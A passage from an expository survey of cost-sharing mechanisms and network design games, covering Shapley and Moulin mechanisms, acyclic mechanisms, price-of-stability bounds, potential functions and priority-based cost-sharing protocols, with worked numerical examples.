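A grant that covers part of the cost can reduce the loss. Suppose the provider divides every Shapley share by γ, so that users pay 1/γ of the cost. Fewer people refuse a service that is worth providing to them, but some accept a service that costs more than it is worth. The social cost is then at most H(n)/γ + γ − 1 times the minimum, where n is the number of potential users. This bound is lowest when γ = √H(n).

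| Potential users | Ratio with full cost recovery | Lowest ratio with a grant | Share of cost users pay at the lowest ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.93 | 2.42 | 58% |
| 100 | 5.19 | 3.56 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 4.47 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 14.39 | 6.59 | 26% |

For ten users, a grant of 42% of the cost improves the guarantee only modestly. Larger grants also have limited benefit, because no Moulin mechanism can keep the ratio below the order of √log n for every submodular problem, however little of the cost it recovers. VCG, which is not a Moulin mechanism, achieves a ratio of 1 but is open to collusion.

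### Is the Shapley mechanism the best possible?

For particular values, the welfare loss can be avoided. If the mechanism instead offered the three towns shares of 2.5, 5 and 8.5 million, and their values were 3, 5.5 and 9 million, they would all accept and keep the surplus of 1.5 million. With suitable shares for smaller groups, this method is also cross-monotonic. But a provider who doesn't know the values can't choose shares to fit them.

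Moulin and Shenker proved that among budget-balanced Moulin mechanisms for a given submodular cost function, the Shapley mechanism has the smallest worst-case loss. If we sum the shares on arrival for each order and average these sums over all orders, the result is the same for every such method, 19.5 million for the waterworks. Under the Shapley value, every order gives exactly 19.5 million. Under any other method, some order gives more, and values just below the shares in that order cause a larger loss.

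The shares of 2.5, 5 and 8.5 million illustrate this. If C leaves first, A and B must split 10 million. If one of them leaves next, the other faces its stand-alone cost of 6 or 8 million. Adding up the share each user faces when it leaves gives an average of 20.5 million across the two possible orders, which is 4.5 million more than the total cost of 16 million. The worst-case loss is therefore at least 4.5 million, compared with 3.5 million for the Shapley mechanism.

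This argument for the Shapley value depends on judging mechanisms by their worst case, not on fairness. A provider with good information about users' likely willingness to pay might reasonably prefer other cost shares.

Moulin and Shenker (2001), in *Strategyproof sharing of submodular costs*, also compare the Shapley mechanism's worst welfare loss with VCG's worst budget imbalance. For the waterworks, the loss is at most 3.5 million and VCG's deficit at most 5 million. The loss is always smaller with two or three users, but either can be larger with more. On a 12-dollar link with ten users, VCG's deficit is at most 12 dollars, but the Shapley mechanism can lose 23 dollars of surplus. The two amounts are not equivalent, though, because somebody else can pay a deficit but nobody benefits from lost surplus.

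Moulin and Shenker compared only mechanisms of Moulin's type. In *Is Shapley cost sharing optimal?* (2018), Dobzinski, Mehta and colleagues ask whether the result holds beyond that type. They start with *excludable public goods*. Such a good, like the 12-dollar link, costs the same however many people use it, but the provider can exclude people. For these goods, the Shapley mechanism has the smallest worst-case loss of all truthful, budget-balanced mechanisms that treat users with equal reports equally and don't use randomness.

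Their second result drops equal treatment and allows random choices and approximate budget balance. Even then, no mechanism improves on the Shapley mechanism by more than a constant factor, so a loss that grows like log k is unavoidable. Their third result covers any cost function that never falls when someone joins, whether or not it is submodular. One combination of VCG and the Shapley mechanism never runs a deficit and still has a good guarantee on welfare loss, although it may collect more than the cost.

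The welfare loss can be much larger when the provider cannot exclude anyone. *On the optimality of Shapley mechanism for funding public excludable goods* (2023) considers a good that must be offered to everyone or no one. Suppose it costs 1 and each of n people values it at just under 1. If a truthful mechanism provides the good without running a deficit, somebody pays at least 1/n. Now lower that person's value to just under 1/n. The mechanism can no longer provide the good, because otherwise the person could have reported this lower value when their true value was just under 1, and paid less. The social cost is then about n − 1 + 1/n, whereas providing the good would cost 1. For ten people, the ratio of these costs is 9.1, compared with 2.93 for the Shapley mechanism when exclusion is possible. If the mechanism does not provide the good even at the original values, the ratio is almost 10.

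The same paper studies people who sign up under several names, which can benefit them under Shapley shares. Suppose three people value a 12-dollar link at 10, 3.50 and 3.50 dollars. The last two refuse to pay 4 dollars each, and the first won't pay 12 alone. If the first person registers twice, there are four shares of 3 dollars and everyone accepts. That person pays 6 dollars for a link they value at 10, and the others gain as well. So the mechanism isn't truthful once people can invent identities, but the paper concludes that the mechanism's worst-case guarantee remains optimal.

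The problem is more serious when participants can hide network connections as well as misstate their values. *Cost Sharing under Private Valuation and Connection Control* shows that no truthful and socially efficient mechanism can then guarantee to recover any fixed fraction of the cost.

### When cross-monotonic shares can't cover the bill

For many costs that aren't submodular, no cross-monotonic method can balance the budget. One example is the three travellers from the section on the core, who need two 1-euro tickets although any pair needs only one. A cross-monotonic method never lowers anyone's share when others leave, so each traveller pays no more in the group of three than in any pair. If no pair pays more than its ticket costs, the three together pay at most 1.50 euros, or 75% of the bill.

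Immorlica, Mahdian and Mirrokni (2008) developed a general technique for finding such limits. In facility location, where a provider chooses which depots to open and connects each customer to one of them, they show that no cross-monotonic method can guarantee to recover more than a third of the cost. A provider who raised the shares to recover the full cost would have to charge up to three times the lowest possible cost.

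*Beyond Moulin Mechanisms* (Mehta, Roughgarden and Sundararajan, 2008) introduces *acyclic mechanisms*, which get around some of these limits by making offers one at a time. As soon as someone refuses, the round ends and the next starts without that person.

To see why the order helps, suppose that serving either of two customers alone costs 5 dollars and serving both costs 15. The first customer always pays 5 dollars. The second pays 10 if the first is also served, and 5 otherwise. The service is worth 4 dollars to the first customer and 8 to the second. If both get their offers at once, both refuse. The second customer would therefore gain by claiming a value of 10, staying in after the first drops out, and paying only 5. If the first customer gets an offer first, that customer refuses and the round ends. The second customer's only offer is then 5 dollars, so that customer has no reason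 to lie.

This works if removing customers later in the order never changes the shares of earlier ones. Many standard algorithms for designing low-cost networks automatically produce suitable shares and orders. The table compares the limits on Moulin mechanisms with what acyclic mechanisms guarantee for k customers. Entries containing k show only how the quantity grows with k.

| Problem | Cost recovered: Moulin, at most | Cost recovered: acyclic, at least | Social cost ratio: Moulin, at least | Social cost ratio: acyclic, at most |
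| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posting guards at junctions to watch every street | 1/k^(1/3) | 1/2 | k^(1/3) | log k |
| Buying packages that together serve everyone | 1/√k | 1/log k | √k | log k |
| Opening depots and connecting customers | 1/3 | 62% | log k | log k |
| Steiner trees | 1/2 | 1/2 | log² k | log² k |

The improvement is large for the first two problems, but there is none for Steiner trees. The tradeoff is weaker protection against collusion. Under a Moulin mechanism, a group lie that helps one member must hurt another, whereas under an acyclic mechanism it may help some members as long as at least one gains nothing. That member may also lose nothing by joining the lie, and so might do it to help the others.

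### Several goods at once

Users often want more than one service. At a club with a pool and a gym, someone may value access to both at more than the sum of what each is worth to them alone. Dobzinski and Ovadia, in *Combinatorial Cost Sharing*, handle such cases by running VCG with Hart and Mas-Colell's potential in place of the real cost. With a single service, each user then pays at least their Shapley share, so the charges always cover the cost.

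This *potential mechanism* is truthful even with several services. Its social cost is at most H(n) times the minimum if costs are submodular and 2H(n) times if they are only subadditive.

However, the mechanism can overcharge. For the 12-dollar link, the potential of four users is 25 dollars. If each values the link at 6.26 dollars, their total value is 25.04 dollars, just enough for the mechanism to serve them. If any one of them dropped out, it would serve nobody, so each pays the difference between 25 dollars and the other three users' total value, which is 6.22 dollars. The provider collects 24.88 dollars for a link that costs 12, while the ordinary Shapley mechanism would have charged each user 3 dollars.

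Dobzinski and Ovadia limit the overcharge to a factor of H(n) for submodular costs in three cases: when services complement each other, as the pool and gym do; when values and costs depend only on how many services each user gets; and when there are just two users. But the full version, *Combinatorial Cost Sharing* (2017), shows that the overcharge can grow in proportion to n if each user wants only one of several services. If a mechanism replaces the potential with another symmetric function, always covers its cost and has a reasonable guarantee, it will still, in some cases, both overcharge and miss the lowest social cost by factors on the order of log n.

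*Cost Sharing over Combinatorial Domains* (Birmpas, Markakis and Schäfer, 2019) returns to rising offers, with users choosing the bundle they like best at the current shares. If each good's cost per user falls as more people use it, the charges cover the cost exactly. The social cost is at most 2H(n) times the minimum if a user's value depends only on the number of goods received and each extra good adds no more value than the one before. This mechanism avoids the potential mechanism's overcharging but allows a much narrower range of preferences.

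### Sharing without money

The H(n) − 1 loss also appears when users can't pay at all. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (Onyeze, Lin and colleagues, 2025) considers research groups that share a telescope over many periods. The telescope can run in only some periods, and several groups can use the same data. A group might understate its interest, hoping that others will use up their own claims.

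In their scheme, each group receives a budget of artificial credits in proportion to its fair share. In every period, the groups bid these credits in a truthful cost-sharing mechanism designed for money. Each group bids its real values multiplied by a fixed factor, chosen so that its credits last until the end. Onyeze and colleagues show that there is an equilibrium in which all groups bid this way and none could gain more than a negligible amount per period by switching strategies.

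Without money, there is no common unit for adding up the groups' gains, so Onyeze and colleagues use a version of the core as their benchmark. An outcome is in this core if no coalition could make all its members better off by using its own share of the periods. The distance from the core depends on how much welfare the underlying mechanism can lose when it uses money, counting any overcharge as a loss. For the mechanisms of Moulin and Shenker and of Dobzinski and Ovadia, that loss is at most H(n) − 1 times the cost.

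A simpler mechanism opens the telescope whenever the bids cover the cost and charges groups in proportion to their bids. It has no such loss, and its outcome is almost exactly in the core. But the mechanism isn't truthful, so this holds only if groups do no more than scale their real values when they bid. Onyeze and colleagues prove that truthful mechanisms satisfying some mild conditions can't improve on H(n) − 1 here either.

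## How much is wasted when users choose their own routes?

Under a truthful mechanism, the provider designs the network. On many networks, though, users pick their own routes, and the designer controls only the rule for dividing each link's cost. Anshelevich and colleagues study the simplest rule, which splits the cost equally among the link's users. They ask how much more the users' network costs than the cheapest network that would connect everyone.

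In their game, each of k users wants to connect one place to another and picks a path between them. Every link e has a fixed cost c(e), and x(e) is the number of users whose paths include it. Each user pays

the sum of c(e) / x(e) over all the links on its path.

These are the Shapley charges for the routes the users have chosen. Everyone needs a connection, so social efficiency here means the lowest total cost.

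### The worst equilibrium

In the earlier example of two parallel links costing 1 and k, there is an equilibrium in which all k users choose the expensive link, so the price of anarchy is at least k.

In an equilibrium, k users together pay at most k times the cost of the cheapest network. Each user could switch to the path it would have in that network and pay at most the path's full cost, so no user pays more than the whole network costs. This guarantee is very weak, because users who each built their own cheapest path without sharing anything would also meet it.

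### A cheap network that falls apart

A designer who can propose routes can keep everyone off the expensive parallel link. But users won't always stay on the cheapest routes, even if they start there.

Suppose three users start from the same place and have different destinations. A shared link costing 6.30 dollars leads to a junction, and a free one-way link runs from there to each destination. Each user also has a private link to its destination, which costs 6 dollars for user 1, 3 dollars for user 2 and 2 dollars for user 3. The cheapest network is the shared link with its free branches, which costs each user 2.10 dollars when split equally.

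| Users on the shared link | Cost of the network | Who leaves | Their bill before | Their bill after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6.30 | User 3 | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| 1 and 2 | 8.30 | User 2 | 3.15 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 11.30 | User 1 | 6.30 | 6.00 |
| Nobody | 11.00 | | | |

User 3 saves 10 cents by leaving, but adds 1.05 dollars to each of the other two bills. That increase makes user 2 leave, which in turn makes user 1 leave. The network then costs 1.75 times as much as necessary. If the shared link cost only slightly more than 6 dollars, the ratio would be close to H(3) = 11/6, or about 1.83.

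The example works for any number of users, k. Let the private links cost 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/k, and let the shared link cost slightly more than 1. If m users are on the shared link, each pays slightly more than 1/m. Only m − 1 users have private links that cost more than 1/m, so at least one user on the shared link can save by switching, and does. In the only equilibrium, therefore, everyone uses a private link, at a total cost of H(k). The price of stability is close to 2.93 with 10 users and 5.19 with 100.

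### Why the best equilibrium is never worse than that

Anshelevich and colleagues prove that H(k) is also the upper limit, using a function that Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973. The *potential* of a link with x users is c(e) × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/x), the same number that Hart and Mas-Colell's construction gives for a shared link. A network's potential is the sum of its links' potentials.

When a user leaves a link that had x users, the potential of that link falls by c(e)/x, the share that user was paying. When a user joins a link that already has x users, the potential rises by c(e)/(x + 1), the user's new share. So whenever one user changes route, the potential changes by the same amount as that user's bill, regardless of how other users' bills change. In the example, the potential starts at 11.55 and falls to 11.45, 11.30 and 11.00 as the three users save 10, 15 and 30 cents.

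An equilibrium therefore always exists. Every profitable move lowers the potential, and there are finitely many combinations of routes, so the moves must eventually stop. When they do, no user can save money by changing routes if the others keep theirs.

The potential also stays fairly close to the real cost. For a link in use, the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/x is at least 1 and at most H(k), so

cost of the network ≤ potential ≤ H(k) × cost of the network.

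Now start from the cheapest network and let users move, one at a time, whenever they can save. The potential never rises on the way, which gives

cost of the equilibrium ≤ its potential ≤ potential of the cheapest network ≤ H(k) × lowest cost.

The last step often makes the bound looser than necessary. If no link in the cheapest network has more than ten users, we can replace H(k) with H(10), about 2.93, even if the network has a million users.

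The argument bounds the cost only of equilibria that users can reach from a cheap starting point. If everyone starts on the expensive parallel link, they are already in an equilibrium, and no user can lower the potential by switching alone.

### Traffic and delay

The H(k) bound still holds when link costs aren't fixed, provided each additional user adds less to a link's cost than the one before, as when a bigger cable costs more in total but less per user. Anshelevich and colleagues show that it also holds when links can take only a limited number of users, and when users care about the length of their route as well as its price. The same proof works outside networks, for people choosing among any sets of shared resources.

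Congestion is harder to handle because each extra user increases the delay for others on the same link. If delay grows in proportion to the number of users on a link, and everyone minimizes payment plus delay, the price of stability is at most 2H(k). If there are no payments and users minimize only delay, it is at most 2, or at most 4/3 if they all start from the same source.

The guarantee can fail when delays grow very suddenly. Suppose ten users choose between a link that costs 1.01 dollars with no delay and a free link where each user's delay is worth 1/(11 − x) dollars when x users are on it. One user on the free link loses 10 cents to delay, nine lose 50 cents each, and ten lose a dollar each. If everyone shares the paid link, each pays 10.1 cents, so one user can save a tenth of a cent by moving to the free link. The remaining nine then pay 11.2 cents each, while a second user on the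 free link would lose 11.1 cents. Each remaining user in turn gains slightly by switching, until all ten are on the free link and lose 10 dollars in total, although sharing the paid link would have cost them only 1.01 dollars together. This is the only equilibrium, so the price of stability is almost as bad as the worst price of anarchy under equal shares.

### Finding a cheap equilibrium

A designer who knows that a fairly cheap equilibrium exists still has to work out which routes to propose. Anshelevich and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network has an equilibrium below a given cost.

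The proof turns three-dimensional matching, a problem known to be NP-hard, into a network. Suppose 30 users belong to three groups of ten and all want to reach the same destination. They can travel free to certain hubs, each open to one particular member of each group, and a link from any hub to the destination costs 3 dollars. At most three users can share a hub, so no network costs less than 30 dollars, and a network costing exactly 30 must have ten hubs with three users each. Such a network would be an equilibrium, because each user pays 1 dollar and would pay the full 3 dollars at any other hub open to them, since those hubs are all empty. Deciding whether ten hubs can serve all 30 users this way is the three-dimensional matching problem.

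A designer could instead start from a network that is cheap but not necessarily the cheapest, and let users improve their routes. By the potential argument, the resulting equilibrium costs at most H(k) times as much as the starting network. But reaching it may take extremely long. Anshelevich and colleagues build a network in which users' best moves imitate a binary counter, with three users for each digit. Six users make 14 moves while counting from 00 to 11. With 60 users, the counter has 20 digits and runs through more than a million values. The paper leaves open whether a better order of moves always avoids such long runs.

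This seems less worrying in practice than in theory, because users rarely change route for a negligible saving. Suppose 100 users start from a network that costs 1,000 dollars and move only if they save at least 1 dollar. The potential starts at no more than 5,187 dollars and falls by at least 1 dollar with each move, so they stop after at most 5,187 moves. The result may not be an exact equilibrium, but no user could save a dollar by changing route alone, and the bound on the network's cost still holds.

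### Links that work in both directions

The three-user example needs one-way links. If the free links worked in both directions, everyone could share user 3's private link, which costs 2 dollars, then go back to the junction and continue to their own destinations. The network would cost 2 dollars instead of 6.30, and nobody would want to switch routes.

Waste can still occur when links are two-way. Suppose two users can each build a direct link to the source for 2 dollars, and a link between their homes costs 1.01 dollars. The cheapest network uses one direct link and the link between the homes, for a total of 3.01 dollars. The user at the far end would pay 1 dollar for half of the direct link and 1.01 dollars for the link between the homes. That comes to 2.01 dollars, so this user saves a cent by building a direct link instead. In the only equilibrium, both users build direct links, for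 a total of 4 dollars.

The ratio in this example approaches 4/3, and Anshelevich and colleagues prove that two users with a common source can't do worse. One-way links allow a ratio of H(2), or 1.5. The proof shows what the second direction adds. In the cheapest network, let s be the total cost of the links that only one user uses and t the cost of the links they share. Let S and T be the same quantities in an equilibrium that they reach from it. The potential argument gives

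S + 1.5T ≤ s + 1.5t.

With two-way links, each user can also travel along the cheapest network to the other user's home and follow the other's current route from there. This costs at most s plus half the cost of the other user's route. Neither user gains by switching, so each one's unshared links cost at most s plus half the cost of the other's unshared links. Adding these two conditions gives S ≤ 4s. Adding eight-ninths of the first inequality to one-ninth of this one gives S + T ≤ (4/3)(s + t).

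With more users, the worst possible price of stability depends on where they are. In a *multicast* game, everyone connects to the same source. A *broadcast* game is a multicast game with a user at every junction. The table gives the exact value where it is known, and otherwise the range in which researchers have shown it to lie.

| Users | One-way links | Two-way links, any pairs of places | Two-way, multicast | Two-way, broadcast |
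| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.542 to 1.634 | 1.524 to 1.532 | 1.486 |
| Any number k | H(k) | At least 2.245, at most about H(k/2) | At least 1.862, at most of order log k / log log k | At least 1.818, at most a constant |

Most of the figures for two-way links come from the survey of earlier results in *The Price of Stability for Undirected Broadcast Network Design* (Bilò, Flammini and Moscardelli, 2013). Bilò, Caragiannis and colleagues established the lower limits for large numbers of users. For three users, Christodoulou and colleagues set an upper limit of 1.65, which Bilò and Bove later reduced to 1.634.

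The proven upper limit for general networks is far above the worst known example. *An Upper Bound on the Price of Stability of Undirected Network* (2014) and the later *Improved bounds on equilibria solutions in the network design game* lowered the limit from H(k) to about H(k/2). For 1,000 users, the limit fell from 7.5 to about 6.8, but the worst network anyone has found has a ratio of about 2.25. The true limit could still be a small constant, as it is for some simple layouts. Fanelli and colleagues proved a limit of 3/2 when the links form a ring.

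### When every junction has a user

For broadcast games, Fiat and colleagues showed that the upper limit grows no faster than log log k. Lee and Ligett reduced that to log log log k in *Improved Bounds on the Price of Stability in Network Cost Sharing Games*. Bilò, Flammini and Moscardelli then proved that a constant upper limit holds for any number of users.

The proof relies on neighbours having similar bills. In a cheapest network where every link costs 1, each link on the way to the source carries at least one more user than the link before it, because every junction adds a user of its own. So if two users are d links apart, one pays at most 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/d more than the other.

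Suppose someone saves money by adding a new link of cost w that isn't in the cheapest network. Others could share this link for at most w/2 each, and since their bills were similar, rerouting many of them through it would lower the potential. The sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/d grows so slowly that this works for users up to a distance that increases exponentially with w. Expensive new links therefore end up very far apart, which keeps their combined cost within a constant multiple of the cheapest network's cost. As users keep moving, neighbours' bills can become less similar. When the differences become too large, Bilò, Flammini and Moscardelli reroute users along the cheapest network in a way that also lowers the potential.

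This argument fails when some junctions have no users. If nobody is located along a path of d links, a single user may be alone on all of them and pay d more than a neighbour at the other end. This is one reason multicast games are harder. Freeman, Haney and Panigrahi (2016), in *On the Price of Stability of Undirected Multicast Games*, call the price of stability of multicast games the main open problem in the field.

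The potential alone isn't enough to answer these questions either. Kawase and Makino showed that, even in broadcast games, the cost of the equilibrium with the lowest potential can exceed any fixed multiple of the cheapest network's cost. Those games have a cheaper equilibrium, but finding it requires a different argument.

The gap for multicast and general games still seems to be open as of December 2026, although AI systems have solved many long-standing problems in theoretical computer science this year. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of such results, includes none on the price of stability.

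All these limits assume that somebody guides users to a good equilibrium. Charikar and colleagues studied multicast users who arrive one at a time without guidance, each picking the cheapest path given the earlier users' choices. After the last arrival, the network costs at most on the order of log² k times the minimum. If the users then keep improving their routes until they reach an equilibrium, the limit is on the order of log³ k. That is much worse than a constant, but far better than the price of anarchy of k when k is large. Starting from an empty network evidently rules out the worst equilibria, such as everyone using the expensive link.

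### Users of different sizes

Equal shares may seem unfair if one user sends a hundred times as much traffic as another. Splitting each link's cost in proportion to traffic would address this, but the game would no longer have a potential function.

Suppose two users of sizes 1 and 3 split the cost of a $12 link in proportion to their sizes. If the small user joins first, it pays $12 on joining and the large user then pays $9, so the joining payments add up to $21. If the large user joins first, it pays $12 and the small user then pays $3, which adds up to $15. A potential has to change by exactly what each user pays on joining, so none exists here, because its total change would have to equal both 21 and 15.

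With two users, we can repair this by multiplying each payment by the user's size. The total is then 39 in either order (12 + 27 or 36 + 3). Anshelevich and colleagues use this method to prove that an equilibrium exists whenever no link is useful to more than two users. The method fails with three users, because the total again depends on the order. For users of sizes 1, 2 and 3 on the same link, it is 46 if they arrive from smallest to largest and 47.60 from largest to smallest.

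Chen and Roughgarden proved that three users of different sizes may have no equilibrium if each has to choose a definite route. If all users have the same origin and destination, an equilibrium exists and the price of stability is 1, as it is with equal shares.

Even when an equilibrium exists, it can be very expensive. Suppose ten users have sizes 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. They can share a link costing 1 dollar, or each can use a private link costing 50 cents. The largest user on the shared link is bigger than all the others on it combined, so that user pays more than 50 cents and leaves. The next largest user then leaves for the same reason, and so on until everyone has a private link and the network costs 5 dollars instead of 1. With k users, the ratio is k/2, so the price of stability can grow in proportion to the number of users.

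The example needs users whose sizes keep doubling. The thirtieth user would be more than 500 million times as large as the first, so a ratio of 15 is unlikely to arise this way on a real network. But even two users can waste a lot. Suppose one is nine times as large as the other and they share a 10-dollar link, so the large user pays 9 dollars and the small one pays 1 dollar. The large user could instead use a private link for 8.90 dollars, and the small user could use one for 9.90. The large user switches to save 10 cents, and the small user then switches too rather than pay 10 dollars alone. The total cost rises from 10 dollars to 18.80. For two users of sizes 1 and w, with w at least 1, Anshelevich and colleagues state a limit of 1 + 1/(1 + w), which would be 1.10 here. This appears to be a slip for 1 + w/(1 + w), or 1.90, which the example's ratio of 1.88 approaches.

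The guarantee improves if we accept routes that are only roughly stable. Let W be the users' total size and let the smallest user have size 1. Chen and Roughgarden showed that there is always a set of routes that costs at most on the order of log W times the minimum, and in which no user could cut its bill by more than a factor on the order of the logarithm of the largest user's size by switching routes. The second factor is a weakness, since a user who could halve its bill would probably do so.

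### When groups can change routes together

The users on the expensive parallel link would all pay less if they moved to the cheap link together, but none of them gains by moving alone. A *strong equilibrium* is a set of routes in which no group of users can all pay less by switching together. This rules out bad equilibria that persist only because users don't coordinate.

With equal shares, even the worst strong equilibrium costs at most H(k) times the minimum. If all k users moved together to the cheapest network, at least one of them wouldn't gain, so that user already pays no more than its share of the cheapest network with k users. If only the other k − 1 users moved, at least one of them wouldn't gain either, so that user pays no more than its share of the cheapest network with k − 1 users. The same argument applies until one user is left, who pays no more than the full cost of its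 path in the cheapest network.

If users joined the cheapest network one at a time, in the reverse of this order, each would pay on arrival an amount equal to the limit on their bill. On a link e with x users, the first to arrive would pay c(e), the second c(e)/2, and so on down to c(e)/x. The limits therefore add up to the potential of the cheapest network, which is at most H(k) times its cost.

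The example of the three users with private links shows that this limit is tight for one-way links. No group of them would all gain by going back to the shared link, so their 11-dollar network is a strong equilibrium. For two-way links, Bilò, Flammini and Moscardelli report Albers's result that the worst ratio grows at least as fast as the square root of log k and at most as fast as log k.

However, a network may have no strong equilibrium. Suppose two one-way links, each costing 4 dollars, lie one after the other. User 1 must take the first link, then either the second link or a private road costing 1 dollar. User 2 must take the second link, and can reach it by either the first link or another private road costing 1 dollar. Each user prefers the private road, because even half of the other link would cost 2 dollars. So the only equilibrium has both users on private roads, paying 5 dollars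 each. It is not strong, because they could both cut their bills to 4 dollars by sharing the two links, though each could then save another dollar by going back to its private road. Epstein and colleagues identified network layouts that rule out such cases.

In *Network Cost-Sharing without Anonymity* (2016), Tim Roughgarden and Okke Schrijvers extended these results to links whose cost depends on who uses them, as when a cable's price depends on the largest bandwidth any user needs. They assume that each link's cost is submodular and that its users pay Shapley shares. If users join a link one at a time, the Shapley shares they owe on joining add up to the same total in any order, which is not true of proportional shares. The game therefore has a potential function, which guarantees an equilibrium.

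Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that the summability number α, which measures the loss under Moulin mechanisms, also limits the waste when users choose their own routes. The worst strong equilibrium and any equilibrium that minimizes the potential each cost at most α times the minimum. The proof is the same as the one above for equal shares, except that α replaces H(k) in limiting the total users would pay if they joined the cheapest network one at a time. They also show that neither limit can be lowered for any class of submodular link costs.

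| How the cost of a link depends on its users | Limit on the ratio |
| --- | --- |
| It is the same for any number of users | H(k) |
| It follows the costs of the three-town waterworks | 1.22 |
| It grows with the square root of the number of users | 2 |
| It is proportional to the number of users | 1 |

The potential waste is greatest when a link costs the same however many users it has. A user who leaves doesn't reduce that cost, so their whole share shifts to the remaining users. When a link's cost is proportional to the number of users, a departure reduces the cost by exactly what that user was paying, so nobody else's bill changes and self-interested users choose the cheapest network.

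## Can another division of link costs do better than equal shares?

When users split each link's cost equally, k of them can get stuck in an equilibrium that costs k times as much as necessary. *Designing Network Protocols for Good Equilibria* (Chen, Roughgarden and Valiant, 2010) asks whether a designer could avoid this by dividing the cost of each link differently.

The designer of the cost shares must meet three requirements. First, the users of a link must together pay exactly what it costs, though they may pay different amounts. Second, their shares may depend on who uses the link but not on the routes people take elsewhere, so each link's operator can work out the charges without monitoring the rest of the network. Third, every network must have at least one equilibrium in which each user takes a definite route.

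### Charging users in a fixed order

The simplest alternative to equal shares is to rank all users in advance and charge the whole cost of each link to its highest-ranked user. In the earlier example of two parallel links, costing 1 dollar and 1.90 dollars, equal shares can leave both users stuck on the expensive one. Under this rule, user 1, who ranks higher, would pay the full 1.90 dollars for the expensive link, so it saves 90 cents by moving to the cheap one. User 2 would then have to pay 1.90 dollars alone, so it moves too and pays nothing. The only equilibrium is the cheapest network.

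This rule is unfair because user 1 pays a dollar and user 2 pays nothing for the same service, which violates the symmetry axiom. In *Improved Price of Anarchy via Predictions*, Gkatzelis, Kollias and colleagues (2022) suggest drawing the order at random or changing it from time to time. But the draw has to come before users choose their routes. Otherwise, each of the two users expects to pay half the cost of a shared link, and the expensive link is an equilibrium again.

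Priority also works on larger networks if links run both ways and everyone connects to the same source. Each user can connect to the location of any higher-ranked user and follow that user's route from there for free. So in equilibrium each user pays at most the cost of the cheapest path to either the source or a higher-ranked user.

These payments can't all be large. Take the j users who pay the most, and let d be the smallest of their payments. Any two of them are at least d apart, and each is at least d from the source. A round trip along the cheapest network that visits all of them and the source costs at most twice as much as the network, because it needs each link at most twice. It has at least j + 1 legs, each costing d or more, so

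j-th largest payment ≤ 2/(j + 1) × lowest cost.

Adding this up for all k users gives a total of at most 2(H(k + 1) − 1) times the lowest cost. For 100 users, this factor is 8.4, compared with 100 under equal shares. An equilibrium is also easy to find by having users choose in order of rank. Nobody has to reconsider, because lower-ranked users never affect the bills of those above them.

Chen and colleagues show that simple priority rules are essentially the best possible on two-way networks. When users want to connect different pairs of places, the best achievable ratio grows like a power of log k, according to *A Characterization of Undirected Graphs Admitting Optimal Cost Shares* (2017).

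One-way links are different, because users can't travel to each other's homes. Suppose each of k users can take a private link costing 1 dollar or a shared link that also costs 1 dollar. If everyone is on a private link, anyone who switches is alone on the shared link and still pays 1 dollar, so no rule that covers the cost exactly has a price of anarchy below k. Rules can therefore be compared only by their best equilibrium, and Chen and colleagues prove that equal shares are optimal by that measure for one-way links.

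Priority can do much worse than equal shares. Suppose three users each have a private link costing $1, and a shared link costs $1.10. Under equal shares, all three can stay on the shared link for about 37 cents each. Under priority, user 1 would have to pay the full $1.10, so user 1 takes a private link instead. Users 2 and 3 then face the same choice in turn, so the only equilibrium has all three on private links, at a total cost of $3.

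### Choosing the order to suit the users

The choice of order also affects the total cost. Suppose it costs $1 to link A to the source, $1 to link A to B, and $1.90 to link B to the source. If A ranks first, A and B pay $1 each and build the cheapest network. If B ranks first, B builds its own link to the source for $1.90 and A pays another $1, for a total of $2.90.

A designer who knows where the users are can avoid the bad order by ranking the user nearest the source first, then repeatedly adding the user nearest to the source or to anyone already ranked. The distances at which users are added sum to the cost of the cheapest tree that joins the users and the source by direct paths. That tree costs at most twice as much as the cheapest network, because a round trip of the network uses each link twice, and leaving out one leg of the trip gives a tree of this kind. The price of anarchy is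 therefore at most 2, a bound that Gkatzelis, Kollias and colleagues credit to Chen and colleagues.

No priority order can guarantee a better bound than twice the minimum cost. Suppose ten users and the source are each 1 dollar from a central hub, and a direct link between any two of them costs 1.99 dollars. Connecting everyone through the hub costs 11 dollars. But whatever the order, each user chooses a direct link for 1.99 dollars over paying 2 dollars to go through the hub, so the network costs 19.90 dollars. With more users, the ratio between the two totals gets close to 2.

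### Knowing the network but not the users

A designer often knows the network but not who will use it. Christodoulou, Gkatzelis and colleagues (2020) study rules for this case in *Resource-Aware Protocols for Network Cost-Sharing Games*. The charges on a link may depend on the whole network and on who uses that link, but not on who else is using the network.

Suppose users can take either of two links, whose total costs depend on how many people use them.

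| Link | One user | Two users | Three users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Second | 5 | 9 | 12 |

A single user should take the second link, but two or three should share the first. The table shows what happens when three users arrive. Under priority, users are ranked, and each pays what it adds to the cost of a link after those ranked above it.

| Rule | Charges if all take the first link | Charges if all take the second link | Equilibrium |
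| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4 | Either |
| Priority | 6, 2, 1 | 5, 4, 3 | Second link only |
| Resource-aware | 5, 2, 2 | 12, 0, 0 | First link only |

Here priority leaves only the bad equilibrium. User 1 would rather pay 5 on the second link than 6 on the first, and the other users then follow.

The resource-aware rule sets the charges on each link as if its users were the only ones on the network. If that many users should be on the link, the highest-ranked one pays a fixed 5, the lowest cost of serving one person, and the others split the rest. If they should be elsewhere, the highest-ranked user pays the whole cost. When all three users are on the second link, user 1 ranks highest and pays the full 12, so user 1 would rather move to the first link and pay 6 alone. If the users divide between the links, each link has a highest-ranked user, and the lower-ranked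 of those two can always pay less by moving to the other's link.

Christodoulou and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind has a price of anarchy of 1 on *series-parallel* networks, which are built by joining smaller pieces end to end or side by side. The result requires all users to share a starting point and a destination, and each extra user to add strictly less to a link's cost than the one before.

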